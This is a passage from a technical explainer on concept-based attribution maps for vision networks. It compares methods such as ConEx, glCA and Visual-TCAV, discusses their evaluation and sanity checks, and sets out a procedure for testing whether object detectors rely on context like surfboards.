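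| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients on pixels | 49.12 | 11.54 |
| Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient method | 54.81 | 12.74 |
| Integrated Iterated Attributions | 58.03 | 9.53 |
| ConEx | 59.11 | 8.49 |

ConEx scored best in all nine combinations of network and data set, but it led Integrated Iterated Attributions, an earlier method from the same group, by only 0.5 to 1.3 points on insertion and 0.4 to 1.4 on deletion. ConEx probably has some advantage because its fifth step resembles the deletion test, in that both remove part of the image and measure the fall in probability. More importantly, the tests score the combined map for a class, so they show that the map finds pixels that matter but would give the same result if the labels "floppy ears" and "black nose" were swapped.

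The vectors seem to matter. When Elisha and colleagues built them from full images, as Visual-TCAV does, and left the rest of ConEx unchanged, insertion fell from 59.21 to 56.98 and deletion rose from 8.34 to 10.61. They also say that multiplying by the concept map improves on LRP alone, but they give no figure for LRP alone.

FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, comes closer to testing individual concepts. Its correctness score compares the importance a method assigns to each part with the fall in the class score when that part is removed. ConEx scored 0.64, the highest of six methods. The score is 0.5 plus half the rank correlation between the two, so 0.64 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.28, which means that ConEx's ranking of the parts agreed only weakly with their actual effects.

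In a segmentation test, Elisha and colleagues compared ConEx's maps with outlines of the labelled objects. For ResNet-50, the average IoU was 0.76 for ConEx, 0.75 for Integrated Iterated Attributions and 0.58 for Grad-CAM. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a correct map for a network that relies on the background should match the object's outline poorly, and because ConEx selects its concepts partly for covering the object.

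The results with people were clearer. Elisha and colleagues showed 58 participants an image with one concept highlighted and asked them to find the matching concept among five candidates. They succeeded in 72% of cases with ConEx, compared with 58% for ACE and 34% for MCD, two other methods that discover concepts automatically. Participants could choose up to three candidates, so guessing may succeed in well over 20% of cases. They also recognised 70% of the ConEx concepts, compared with 50% for ACE and 62% for MCD. This recognition is unsurprising, since ConEx starts from phrases for visible parts.

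That starting point makes it less useful for testing whether a network relies on context. A list of visible attributes of a person would probably not include a surfboard, and the coverage threshold favours parts of the object over its surroundings. However, Elisha and colleagues supplied the five bird parts for FunnyBirds themselves, so a tester could also supply "surfboard".

### Credit for other evidence in the same place

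Multiplication can wrongly credit a concept with relevant evidence that only occurs at the same location. Suppose one grid cell covers both the edge of a surfboard and the forearm of the person holding it. The layer detects the surfboard, so the concept map is 1 in that cell. The surfboard vector has a weight of 1 on a channel for long straight edges, which in this cell responds only to the forearm. If that channel's attribution for the "person" score is 0.4, multiplication assigns 0.4 to the surfboard, although the evidence came from the forearm.

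The channel weights limit how much evidence is credited to the wrong concept. If the method multiplied the concept map by an ordinary class map, every concept detected in a cell would receive all the evidence there. The weights restrict each concept to evidence in the channels associated with it. But a channel often responds to several things, and the method has no further way to separate them.

The filter in glCA would let the same relevance through, but LRP would then trace it back to the pixels of the forearm, where the tester could see the mistake. A product of two maps on the grid marks only the cell. The tester can check for this fault by covering the board but not the arm and recomputing the attribution. In this example, the straight-edge channel would stay at 0.4 while the values in the concept map fell.

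Multiplication also penalises weak detections twice, because an activation's relevance and the concept map both depend on the activation's size. If a distant wheel activates the wheel channels half as strongly as a near one, and the rest of the network is linear, removing the distant wheel changes the score half as much. ConEx would give it only a quarter of the near wheel's credit, if both concept map values are below the upper limit. Small and partly hidden objects are therefore likely to look less important than they are.

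### Other ways to measure the contribution

When the rest of the network is linear, exact contributions are possible. Interpretable Basis Decomposition, the 2018 method of Zhou and colleagues, writes the weights w of a class as a combination of labelled concept vectors q_i and a remainder r:

w · a = Σ_i s_i (q_i · a) + r · a

Each concept's contribution is its detection score, q_i · a, multiplied by its coefficient s_i. The contributions and the remainder add up to the class score (apart from any constant term). But the vectors overlap, so a concept's coefficient can change when the tester adds another concept to the list. The equation does not hold if nonlinear layers follow the chosen layer.

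Vanian and colleagues use concept contribution maps to explain a deepfake detector's score as a sum of contributions. The underlying method learns two directions for each concept: a decoding direction that detects the concept, like a classifier CAV, and an encoding direction that describes what the concept adds to the activations, like a pattern CAV. The method compares the image with a baseline, an artificial set of activations for which every concept detector is exactly at its threshold. It divides the difference between their scores among the concepts and patches, and assigns the remainder to a residual.

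Vanian and colleagues replaced all 16 concept values in one image's activations with those of another image. In 87% of cases, the detector then gave the verdict it had given the second image. This is good evidence that the 16 concepts together largely determine the verdict, but because all the values changed at once, it doesn't confirm any single contribution map. They also edited the concept values of misclassified images and corrected the verdict in 99.8% of cases. Because they chose these edits to change the verdict, the result shows that the concept directions can steer the detector but doesn't show that they caused its original mistakes.

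In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) specify concepts with phrases instead of example images. They train a small side network to convert the classifier's activations into the image encoding of CLIP, a model that places pictures and phrases in a common space. The concept score is the match between this encoding and a phrase such as "blue feather". The gradient of that score gives the channel weights for a concept map. To measure the concept's contribution to the class, they replace its most important channels one at a time with the layer's average value and record how far the class probability falls.

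In one of Kuroki and Yamasaki's examples, ResNet-50 mistook an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch. "Yellow" had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and masking the yellow regions corrected the prediction. They had no ground truth for the contributions and judged them only by such examples. Replacing a channel also removes everything else it represents, so the problem of shared channels remains.

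Brocki and Chung's concept saliency maps involve no prediction. They use the gradient of the match v · g(x) with respect to the pixels, which gives finer detail than a grid.

### Grid, pixels and cost

The families differ in the detail of their maps and in where they spend computing time:

| Method | How it measures use | Detail of the map | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| glCA | Relevance that passes the concept filter | Pixels | One backward pass from the layer to the pixels per concept |
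| Visual-TCAV | Integrated Gradients, weighted and masked | Layer's grid | 20 to 300 gradient computations per image and layer |
| ConEx | LRP relevance, weighted and masked | Layer's grid | Finding the concepts; one masked run per concept |
| CE-FAM | Fall in class probability without the concept's channels | Layer's grid | Training the side network; repeated runs per concept |
| Concept contribution maps | Share of the score's difference from a baseline | Layer's grid | Learning the directions for each network |

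Both factors in ConEx have one value per cell of the last convolutional layer, although Elisha and colleagues call their maps pixel-accurate. Enlarging a grid map to the size of the image makes it smooth but adds no information.

Visual-TCAV is efficient for testing many concepts in one layer because the gradients, which take a lot of compute, don't depend on the concept. The tester computes them once, then needs only a weighted sum for each further concept. This makes it a reasonable first screen for a long list of concepts. For the few that score highly, a pixel-level map from glCA can then show whether the evidence came from the board or from the arm beside it.

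### Why vision transformers are harder

All these grid maps rely on each cell describing the part of the image beneath it. This is roughly true in a convolutional network, because each layer combines only neighbouring cells. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch by a list of activations called a token. In every layer, self-attention adds information from other tokens to each token, however far apart their patches are.

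Suppose patch A shows a surfboard and patch B shows sand, so their scores along the surfboard vector are 1 and 0. If attention adds 40% of A's activations to B's token and nothing to A's, the scores become 1 and 0.4, and the concept map now marks the sand too. If the output depends only on B's token, the attribution map marks only B, and the product places the surfboard's whole contribution on the sand. Multiplying the maps can't correct the location because both have the same error. The total may still be a fair measure of how much the network used the concept.

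De Santis and colleagues leave transformers to future work for this reason. Elisha and colleagues build concept vectors for transformers by averaging the tokens that overlap a segment, but limit their explanations to whole classes. They add that a small part such as a beak can be split between patches, and that versions of LRP for transformers rely on approximations that don't hold for attention.

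Kuroki and Yamasaki produce maps for a transformer, ViT-B/16, by arranging its tokens in a grid and treating them like convolutional channels. They compared the maps with outlines of objects, parts, colours and materials, using a score that is 0 for a random region and 1 for a perfect one. Their method, CE-FAM, scored above 0.5 in 19% of these cases and in 78% of cases for the main objects in ImageNet pictures. Two methods that match each concept to single channels scored above 0.5 in less than 2% of the first set of cases. Both CE-FAM results were slightly better than for ResNet-50, so this transformer's tokens evidently retain much information about their own image patches.

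These figures concern where the network detects a concept. Kuroki and Yamasaki examined contributions only for ResNet-50, so they offer no comparable evidence about whether a transformer uses the concept. A tester can at least check the location by covering the board's pixels and running the image again. If the value on the sand then disappears, the evidence came from the board.

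## Checking that a map shows what the model used

A map can mark something other than the concept, or it can mark pixels that made little difference to the output. Motzkus and colleagues tested glCA for both faults. They compared its maps with human outlines of the concepts, and they deleted the highest-ranked pixels and tracked how the detector's scores changed.

Their images came from Broden, a data set in which annotators outlined objects, parts and materials. SSD and Faster R-CNN had not been trained on Broden, but they detected COCO objects in its images well. The concepts included object parts, such as "eye" and "wheel", and scenery, such as "clouds" and "water". For each concept, the researchers compared a classifier CAV, a pattern CAV, a Net2Vec vector and a simplified pattern CAV. The simplified version omits division by the label variance. This changes the vector's length but not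 its direction, so the two pattern CAVs should give the same map after rescaling.

### The localisation score

The localisation score is the fraction of a map's positive relevance that falls inside the annotated concept area:

μ = R⁺_inside / R⁺_total

Suppose a map for "wheel" assigns relevance of 6 to the wheel, 3 to the bodywork, 1 to the road and −4 to the sky. The score excludes negative relevance, so it is 6/(6 + 3 + 1), or 0.6.

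What counts as a good score depends on the concept's size. Relevance spread evenly over a picture would score 0.02 for a wheel that covers 2% of it and 0.4 for a plant that covers 40%. A score of 0.3 is therefore far above chance for the wheel but below chance for the plant. The score also doesn't measure how much the model used the concept. Dividing every value in the map by 100 leaves the score unchanged, so a concept that contributed almost nothing to the output can still score 0.9.

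When Motzkus and colleagues measured localisation, they started the backward pass from the whole image, including the "surfboard" scores if the image contains a board. A good result on their test therefore doesn't guarantee that a map started from a single "person" score is equally well localised.

### Results by encoding and layer

Motzkus and colleagues plot the scores for "ear", "eye", "plant" and "wheel" across SSD's backbone and the extra layers after it. For most concepts, Net2Vec's best layer had the highest score, as expected, because Net2Vec fits its weights to outlines and the score measures agreement with outlines. The pattern CAVs scored much lower in most layers. Their maps also highlighted other parts of the object, and background that tends to appear with the concept.

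"Plant" was an exception, where the pattern CAVs localised best and the classifier CAV and Net2Vec found no good encoding. The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it. Size may be part of the reason, because plants often fill much of a picture, so a scattered map is penalised less.

Net2Vec's localisation rose and fell with its IoU on new images, so a tester can use IoU to choose a layer before computing any maps. Classifier accuracy did not help with this choice, so a tester who uses classifier CAVs needs outlines for at least some test images, even though fitting the vector requires none. The same range of layers localised best across the encodings, which suggests that this range depends more on the network than on the fitting rule.

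An average score can hide large differences between images. Sorting by concept usage grouped wheels of similar size, orientation and setting, so it makes sense to report localisation separately for such groups. Otherwise a vector that works for large bicycle wheels could pass even if it works poorly for other wheels.

### Two explanations for a low score

Suppose the "wheel" map for a car scores 0.2, with most of the relevance on the road and the doors. The vector may be poor. If the positive examples showed wheels on roads and the negatives showed neither, the vector will partly represent roads. Or the network may recognise wheels partly by the road beneath them, in which case the map is right.

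The localisation score cannot separate the two because it is based on the assumption, stated by Motzkus and colleagues, that the network detects a concept from the concept's own pixels. Choosing the encoding with the highest score therefore favours vectors that leave out context, which is a problem when testing whether the network relies on context.

Refitting the vector can help show whether the vector or the network links the road to wheels. The tester adds negative examples that show roads and cars with their wheels hidden, so that the road no longer predicts the label. If the new vector's map moves to the wheels, the old vector was probably the cause. If covering the road still lowers the activation along the new vector, the network probably uses the road to detect wheels.

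### Deleting the highest-ranked pixels

For glCA, the deletion test starts from one detected object and removes pixels in the order given by the concept-conditioned map. If the map is faithful, the object's class score should fall quickly.

In SSD, for "eye" and "wheel", deleting pixels in the order given by glCA lowered the class score much faster than deleting random pixels. The pattern CAV did especially well. With Net2Vec, the score fell similarly in the first steps but then stayed noticeably higher, especially in one layer where Net2Vec had found no suitable encoding.

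Deleting random pixels is an easy baseline to beat. Suppose a bicycle covers 10,000 of an image's 100,000 pixels. Deleting 5,000 pixels at random removes about 5% of the bicycle, while deleting the top 5,000 pixels of any map confined to the bicycle removes half of it, so even a "wheel" map scattered over the frame and saddle would easily beat random deletion.

The pattern CAV illustrates the problem, because it ranks first on the deletion test but last on the localisation score for most concepts. Motzkus and colleagues suggest that it encodes more context, which shifts its maps from the concept towards features that matter for the object generally. Deleting those features lowers the class score, so less specific maps do better on this test.

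During deletion, the researchers also tracked the localisation score and the share of relevance in the concept vector's direction. Both fell sharply in the first steps. This is good evidence that the highest-ranked pixels were the ones that contributed to that direction, but weaker evidence that the direction represents the named concept, because a "surfboard" vector that actually represented waves would also pass this test.

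A stricter test would compare the glCA ranking with an ordinary LRP ranking, recording both the class score and the activation along the concept vector. The LRP ranking should lower the class score faster, since its map includes all the evidence, while the glCA ranking should lower the concept's activation faster. If the LRP ranking lowers both faster, the filter has added nothing.

How the tester deletes pixels also affects the result. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced patches with a blurred copy of the same image, which removes texture but keeps the colours. They point out that any deletion produces a partly implausible image, and that different methods give different measurements.

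### An experiment with a known answer

All these tests lack a correct answer to compare the map with. De Santis and colleagues created one by controlling what their networks could learn. They took pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras and pasted a tag into some of them. Each tag was a coloured square with a letter, "C" for cucumbers, "T" for taxis and "Z" for zebras, and its size and position varied. They then trained five small networks on data in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the pictures had a tag.

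Each network was tested on 200 pictures per class with the wrong tag (cucumbers with "T", taxis with "Z" and zebras with "C") to find out which cue it relied on. A network that relies on the object should still classify these pictures correctly, while one that relies on the tag should misclassify them.

Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training pictures rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks mistook for taxis because of the "T" tag. Visual-TCAV's attributions changed accordingly, falling for "cucumber" and rising for the "T" tag. Accuracy on taxis stayed high in every network except the one trained with 100% tags, and the attributions for "taxi" showed the same pattern.

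TCAV did worse. Its scores were right for the network trained without tags, but in the other networks they were high for both objects and tags, even where accuracy showed that one mattered far more than the other. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to TCAV. The researchers computed their own attributions in the last convolutional layer, which is followed only by pooling and the output stage. If they computed TCAV there too, and the output stage is a single linear layer, each vector's TCAV score could only be 0 or 1. A linear output stage would also make the test easier for Visual-TCAV, because Integrated Gradients would have no nonlinearity to handle.

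No concept-conditioned map can mark something that isn't in the picture. In the zebra example, the network trained with 100% tags classified any picture without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z". Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" tag an attribution close to zero, but it couldn't show that the network was relying on the absence of the other two tags. Similarly, if a detector gave people higher scores when there was no car nearby, a tester would have to discover this by comparing images with and without cars.

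The experiment is strong evidence that Visual-TCAV can identify which of two cues dominates over a whole class. It doesn't establish the correct attribution for any single picture. The tags were also separate from the objects and had their own colours, so the two were easier to tell apart than a surfboard and the waves around it.

### Removing the concept inside the network

For larger networks without a known answer, De Santis and colleagues changed the activations directly. At each grid cell, they computed how far the activations a extend along the concept vector p:

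α = (a · p) / ‖p‖²

They then removed the part that exceeds β, the average value of α in images without the concept:

a′ = a − t · max(0, α − β) · p

The concept gradually disappears as t rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the network computes the class score at each step. Because the test subtracts β, it removes only what distinguishes the image from an ordinary image without the concept.

If the attributions are right, removing the concept with the highest attribution should lower the class score most. The table gives the average class score during removal across all tested classes. A lower value means the score fell faster.

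| Network | Highest-ranked concept | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 14.23 | 18.37 | 18.87 |
| InceptionV3 | 11.00 | 12.10 | 12.96 |
| VGG16 | 9.68 | 10.32 | 10.75 |
| ResNet50V2, trained on faces | 5.87 | 8.70 | – |

The averages followed the predicted order in all four networks. Within individual classes, the order also matched in every network except InceptionV3, where the average rank correlation was 0.75. Three concepts would fall in the right order by chance one time in six, so the agreement across many classes is stronger evidence than a perfect correlation in any one of them. However, the attribution and the removal used the same vector, so if that vector has the wrong label, both are wrong.

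Achtibat and colleagues ran a similar test on single channels. They found that a network used a watermark to recognise pictures of safes, and set the 20 most relevant channels to zero one after another. The class confidences indicated that these channels helped the prediction but were not decisive, so the network must also have used other features to recognise the safe. One of the channels also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spiders' webs, so setting it to zero removed more than the watermark.

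### Do the maps depend on the later layers?

A more basic objection is to the alpha1-beta0 rule, which glCA uses throughout the backbone. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (*When Explanations Lie*, 2019) found that maps made with this rule hardly depend on the network's later layers, although those layers determine the prediction.

Sixt and colleagues used a check that Julius Adebayo and colleagues had proposed in 2018. The tester replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the map each time. Random weights make the predictions meaningless, so a map that doesn't change cannot have explained the original predictions. Adebayo's group had reported that one method, guided backpropagation, failed the check. Sixt's group found that several others also failed, including common versions of LRP.

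This happens because the rule counts only positive contributions. In a network with two units per layer, suppose each unit passes 75% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 25% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left unit, the next layer has (0.75, 0.25), and if it starts on the right, the next layer has (0.25, 0.75). The difference between the two results halves with each layer. After five layers they are (0.516, 0.484) and (0.484, 0.516), and after ten they agree to within about a thousandth, so the starting output has almost no influence on the finished map.

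Negative shares prevent this. If each unit sends 150% of its relevance to the unit directly below and −50% to the other, the total stays the same, but the difference between the two units doubles in every layer. Relevance that starts as (1, 0) becomes (1.5, −0.5) and then (2.5, −1.5). Such maps remain sensitive to the output, but they contain large positive and negative values that nearly cancel. Sixt and colleagues found that LRP versions with enough negative relevance passed but gave noisy maps.

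In VGG-16, the alpha1-beta0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same picture were practically identical. A test on 200 images compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Methods that failed the check scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

They also tested a mixture of rules similar to glCA's, with the basic rule in the final dense layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, random weights mainly made whole regions of these maps brighter or darker and left the fine detail unchanged. In ResNet-50, the mixture didn't solve the problem, partly because that network averages over the whole grid before its final layer. Detectors score boxes in particular places, so the ResNet-50 result may not carry over to Faster R-CNN.

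The VGG-16 result matters most for glCA because SSD has a VGG backbone. The concept filter acts on one layer, and alpha1-beta0 then propagates the relevance through the backbone layers below. The filter can still determine how much relevance each grid cell receives, which would explain why maps for different concepts highlight different parts of a picture, but it may have little influence on which pixels beneath the cell receive that relevance. If a surfboard and a forearm share a cell, the fine detail may look much the same whichever one the filter selected. That would remove much of glCA's advantage over methods whose maps have only the resolution of the grid.

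Motzkus and colleagues did not include randomisation in their evaluation. A tester can check whether a map's detail depends on the concept, without changing any weights, by keeping the relevance of a single cell, filtering it with several unrelated vectors and comparing the resulting pixel maps. If the maps are nearly identical after rescaling, their detail gives no information about the concept.

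### The reply to the randomisation tests

Binder and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, argue that such randomisation tests are a poor way to rank methods. When they blurred the highest-ranked patches in 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured the fall in the class score, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than gradient methods. Randomisation tests reversed this order.

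Part of their explanation is that noisy maps do well in the randomisation test. SSIM contains a term for how two maps vary together, and that term is close to zero if either map is random. A map of pure noise would therefore get an almost perfect result while explaining nothing. Gradient maps in deep networks are noisy, which improves their results.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should partly survive when the later layers are randomised, because the earlier layers stay intact. If those layers don't respond to the plain surface of a lake, no later layer can make the lake relevant, whatever its weights. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. They calculate the probability that a group of weak activations outweighs a group of strong ones. For groups of equal size, where every strong activation is at least ten times every weak one, their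 formula gives about 3%.

Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, have a similar effect. When the researchers randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the class scores were still clearly correlated with the original scores. Since the network was behaving much as before, a faithful map should have changed little.

These are convincing arguments against ranking methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues accept that random weights should change a map somewhat, and they recommend the test as a yes-or-no check. But their arguments about random weights don't explain the cat and spaniel comparison, where the network was intact and only the starting output changed. That comparison is the more important one for concept-conditioned maps, because a tester chooses the starting output to examine one particular score.

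Later work has not resolved this question. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) still describes nearly identical maps after randomisation as a problem for methods of this kind. It proposes that these methods' maps represent the input information used in the decision and do not score the inputs. On that view, a bright pixel in a glCA map would be evidence that the model used the pixel's information, but its brightness would not measure how much the pixel contributed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists modified backpropagation rules among the hidden choices that lead to failed checks, and recommends reporting such choices. For glCA, that means stating the rule for each part of the detector.

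### Whether people read the maps correctly

Even a faithful map is of little use if the tester misreads it. Achtibat and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks, one that used a thick black border around the picture and one that did not. They showed people recruited online explanations from one of five methods, with 25 participants per method, and asked whether the border had affected the prediction.

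With CRP, participants answered correctly in 89% of cases where the border had an effect and 73% of cases where it had none. The figures were 75% and 53% for Grad-CAM, and 54% and 50% for Integrated Gradients, where guessing would give 50%. Participants who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, and rated its maps among the clearest. CRP got the lowest clarity rating. Confidence and clarity ratings therefore seem to be a poor guide to how well people understand a map.

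Even with CRP, people wrongly blamed the border in 27% of the cases in which it had no effect, a high rate of false alarms for a test meant to find faults. The participants knew which artefact to look for, which made the task easier than open-ended exploration but similar to using glCA, where the tester names the concept in advance. CRP's explanations included example images for each channel, so the study doesn't show how people would have done with the maps alone.

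In a later version of their paper, De Santis and colleagues gave a similar task to a language model, GPT-5. GPT-5 had to judge from explanations of the tagged-image networks whether the object or the tag mattered more. It was right 98% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 72% with Grad-CAM and 66% with Integrated Gradients. Visual-TCAV's explanations include a numerical score for each concept, so GPT-5 could answer by comparing two numbers. The result shows that the explanations are easy to read, but the evidence that the scores are correct comes from the tagged-image experiment itself.

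### A minimum set of controls

None of the published evaluations combines all the checks that a single map needs. For the effect of a surfboard on a "person" score, a tester should run at least the following five:

1. Random vectors. Fit 19 vectors to random images in the same layer and compute a map for each. If the surfboard vector has a higher localisation score than all 19, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20. Random vectors are a better baseline than the board's share of the picture, because their maps will also tend to fall on objects.
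2. An absent concept. Compute the map for people on beaches without boards, and display it on the same colour scale as the others. The relevance in the surfboard direction should be much lower. If it isn't, the vector responds to the scenery or to something that most images contain.
3. Randomised weights. Randomise only the layers above the concept's layer, since the vector loses its meaning if the activations in its own layer change. Make sure that the detector's scores have changed, then compare the maps with their signs and before any rescaling. Any clear change is a pass, and a larger change is not a better result. Also compute the map for a different class with the trained weights.
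4. Ordinary LRP. Compute the map with the same starting output and rules but without the filter. The filtered map should put a clearly larger fraction of its positive relevance on the board. If ordinary LRP scores 0.30 and the filtered map 0.32, the filter has made almost no difference.
5. Direct intervention. Remove the surfboard direction from the activations and record the "person" score. Separately, cover the board in the image and record the score again. For comparison, remove a random direction by the same amount and cover an equally large patch elsewhere.

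The two interventions in the last control can give different results. If covering the board lowers the "person" score but removing the direction does not, the detector probably uses the board in a way that the vector doesn't capture. If only removing the direction lowers the score, the vector probably represents something besides the board, such as the waves.

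## Testing an object detector for reliance on context

A detector relies on context when a detection depends on something that accompanies the object but is not part of it, such as the surfboard beside a person. A single concept-conditioned map can suggest that a detector relies on context. To find out how often it does, and whether any detections depend on the context, the tester needs many detections and some edited images.

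### The test step by step

For the concept "surfboard" and the class "person", the test could run as follows:

1. State in advance that surfboards should not matter for "person", and how large an effect would count as a fault. For example, removing the board should cost fewer than 1% of detections.
2. Select every "person" detection above the detector's usual score threshold in images with a visible surfboard. Match each one to an annotated person, so that false detections stay out of the sample.
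3. Compute a map for each detection, starting from that one "person" score, and record the concept usage.
4. Aggregate concept usage over the data set. Report the median, the spread, and the share of detections whose usage exceeds that of random vectors.
5. Inspect the detections with the highest and lowest usage, and note what they have in common.
6. Remove the surfboards from the images, run the detector again, and count the lost detections.

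### glCA's test on COCO

Motzkus and colleagues published a partial version of this test. They fitted Net2Vec vectors for "surfboard", "stop sign" and "skis" and computed glCA maps for single "person" detections on COCO images, using one layer of SSD's backbone. In the published examples, positive relevance concentrates on the surfboard, stop sign or skis. They conclude that the detector uses these objects to detect people although it shouldn't need them, and they call for more debugging before anyone uses such detectors in practice.

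The evidence is a set of example maps. The paper doesn't report how many "person" detections showed the pattern, and the researchers didn't edit the accompanying object out of any images to see whether the model still detected a person. They also give no concept usage for these examples, so the strength of the influence is unknown.

Net2Vec fits its vectors to outlines, which makes such maps easier to obtain. If any relevance reaches the chosen channels at the board's location, the filter will tend to keep it. A simple control would be to apply the "skis" vector to the surfboard picture. If that map also highlights the board, the result isn't specific to surfboards.

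### Starting points and context scores

Two years earlier, Dreyer et al. went further, though they used single channels instead of vectors for named concepts. They adapted CRP to two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, and two segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. For a detector, they start the backward pass from the class score of one box. A segmentation network has a score for every class at every pixel, so they start from the chosen class's scores at all pixels where it outscores the other classes. They can also start from only one region, such as the wheels of a bus.

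They then measure how much of a channel's relevance lies outside the object:

C = average over images of (R⁺_outside / R⁺_total)

If a channel has positive relevance of 6 on the person and 2 elsewhere, its context score for that image is 0.25. An annotated mask marks the object for segmentation, and a bounding box marks it for detection. A box around a surfer usually includes much of the surfboard, so relevance on the board would count as relevance on the person. COCO also has outlines of its objects, and a tester should use those instead of the boxes.

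The score depends on the class as well as the channel. One YOLOv6 channel responded to a wave-like texture in the blankets on beds, the feathers of birds and the water around boats. The same channel can therefore respond to the object for one class and to its surroundings for another.

To check the scores, Dreyer et al. replaced the backgrounds of 60 detections with noise or plain colours and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. Channels with high context scores should change most. They compared several ways of computing the score:

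| Map behind the context score | Correlation with the measured change | Typical error, YOLOv5 | Typical error, YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP relevance on pixels | 69.4% | 15.7% | 16.7% |
| LRP relevance on the layer's grid | 66.8% | 21.9% | 16.9% |
| Activations on the layer's grid | 65.1% | 37.7% | 41.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 24.7% | 25.9% | 23.1% |

Activations ranked the channels almost as well as relevance did, but they greatly overestimated context. A channel for giraffe skin is active on every giraffe in the picture, while its relevance for one detection falls mostly on the detected giraffe. The typical error is a rough measure because a channel with 30% of its relevance outside the box need not lose exactly 30% when the background changes.

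### Checking relevance by switching channels off

The faithfulness test alters channels instead of pixels. Dreyer et al. set channels to zero one after another, starting with the most relevant, and recorded the change in the class score (before conversion to a probability). They also did the reverse, starting with all channels at zero and restoring the most relevant first. They ran both tests in many layers, on 100 randomly chosen predictions per network, and averaged the area between each resulting curve and its starting level.

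Ranking channels by activation gave the worst result in all four networks. In YOLOv6, the area for switching channels off was 0.82 with activations, 1.23 with the alpha1-beta0 rule and 1.42 with the epsilon rule (higher is better). The epsilon rule beat alpha1-beta0 on this test in every network. On the reverse test in YOLOv6, alpha1-beta0 did better, with 1.66 against 1.42. Using alpha1-beta0 for glCA's backbone therefore gives worse results on some measures, but not all.

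Relevance was also spread over many channels. With alpha1-beta0, 22% of the channels in YOLOv6 and 52% in YOLOv5 accounted for 80% of the relevance. In a layer with 512 channels, 22% is about 115 channels that a tester would have to inspect and name. Starting from a named concept avoids that work, but the tester will find only the biases they thought to test for.

### Dogs, frisbees and surfboards

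Dreyer et al. found that channels for dog features in YOLOv6 were relevant to "frisbee" detections. They painted the dog out of one picture, and the detector no longer found the frisbee. They also set the dog channels to zero across many pictures. The frisbee score fell by about 6% in pictures with a dog and did not change significantly in pictures without one. The pictures without a dog are a useful control, because their result makes it unlikely that the channels simply encode frisbees.

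A 6% fall in the score would rarely make the detector miss an object. If the score is 2 before it is converted to a probability, for example, the probability falls only from 0.88 to 0.87. The lost frisbee is therefore not a typical case. Removing the dog's pixels also removes all the other information they give the network, so the two experiments may give different results.

Setting "person" channels to zero lowered surfboard scores more than setting "surfboard" channels to zero lowered person scores. An earlier version of the paper by Dreyer et al. shows four pictures in which switching off three of the layer's 512 channels made the detector miss the surfboard.

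The training data may explain this. A person appears in 97% of the COCO pictures with a surfboard, but a surfboard appears in only 5% of the pictures with a person. The network could learn to associate surfboards with people nearby, but its training pictures showed people in far too many other settings for it to rely on a surfboard to detect them. This suggests that the surfboard maps from glCA may show a real but fairly weak influence. Testers can also use percentages like these to choose pairs for the first step, by looking for objects that appear in nearly all of a class's training pictures.

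### How many detections depend on the board

In an example with invented numbers, a tester takes 200 "person" detections with a visible surfboard, paints the surfboard out of each picture and runs the detector again. The detector no longer detects 12 of the 200 people, or 6%.

With a sample of this size, the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, is

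(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is 0.06, n is 200, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 3.5% to 10.2%. The sample is therefore enough to reject a limit of 1%, but not to decide whether the rate is above or below 5%. The formula also assumes independent detections, so ten frames of the same surfer should not count as ten cases.

Some of the 12 losses may come from the editing itself. Every detection in the sample started above the threshold, some only just, so almost any change to the picture will lose a few. Suppose that painting out an equally large patch elsewhere loses 4 people, 2 of whom are also among the 12. The board's absence then accounts for about 8 of the 200 people, or 4%. The detector misses 10 people only when the board is painted out and 2 only when the other patch is. If both edits were equally likely to lose a detection, a split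 at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

The tester should also record changes in score. With a threshold of 0.5, a person whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.6 is still detected, but might be missed in worse light.

### Why a bright map can't replace this count

The board's share of the relevance can be higher or lower than the detection's dependence on it.

Suppose the "person" score is the sum of the evidence from the body and the board, capped at 1, and each supplies 1. LRP assigns half of the score to the board. But the score is still 1 without the board, so the detection doesn't depend on it.

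Now suppose the network subtracts 1 from the sum and replaces negative results with zero. If the body contributes 0.9 and the board 0.3, the score is 0.2. If LRP divides this score in proportion to the two contributions, it assigns a quarter to the board, even though removing the board would reduce the score to zero.

The map helps the tester decide which pictures to edit and where. A data set may contain thousands of detections and dozens of objects that may appear alongside them, and each edit takes time to make and check. Maps take little enough computation that the tester can produce them for all of these. They may also show that the relevance lies on the waves beside the board, in which case the tester should edit the waves too.

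Choosing pictures by their maps biases the count. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 2,000 detections. The tester edits the 200 with the highest concept usage, and the detector loses 24 of them, or 12%. When the tester edits a random 200 of the other 1,800, the detector loses 4, or 2%, which implies about 36 losses among all 1,800. The overall rate is then about (24 + 36)/2,000, or 3%, a quarter of the rate in the first group. The higher rate in the first group also shows that concept usage predicted dependence on context here, so the maps helped in choosing cases.

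### Grouping the cases

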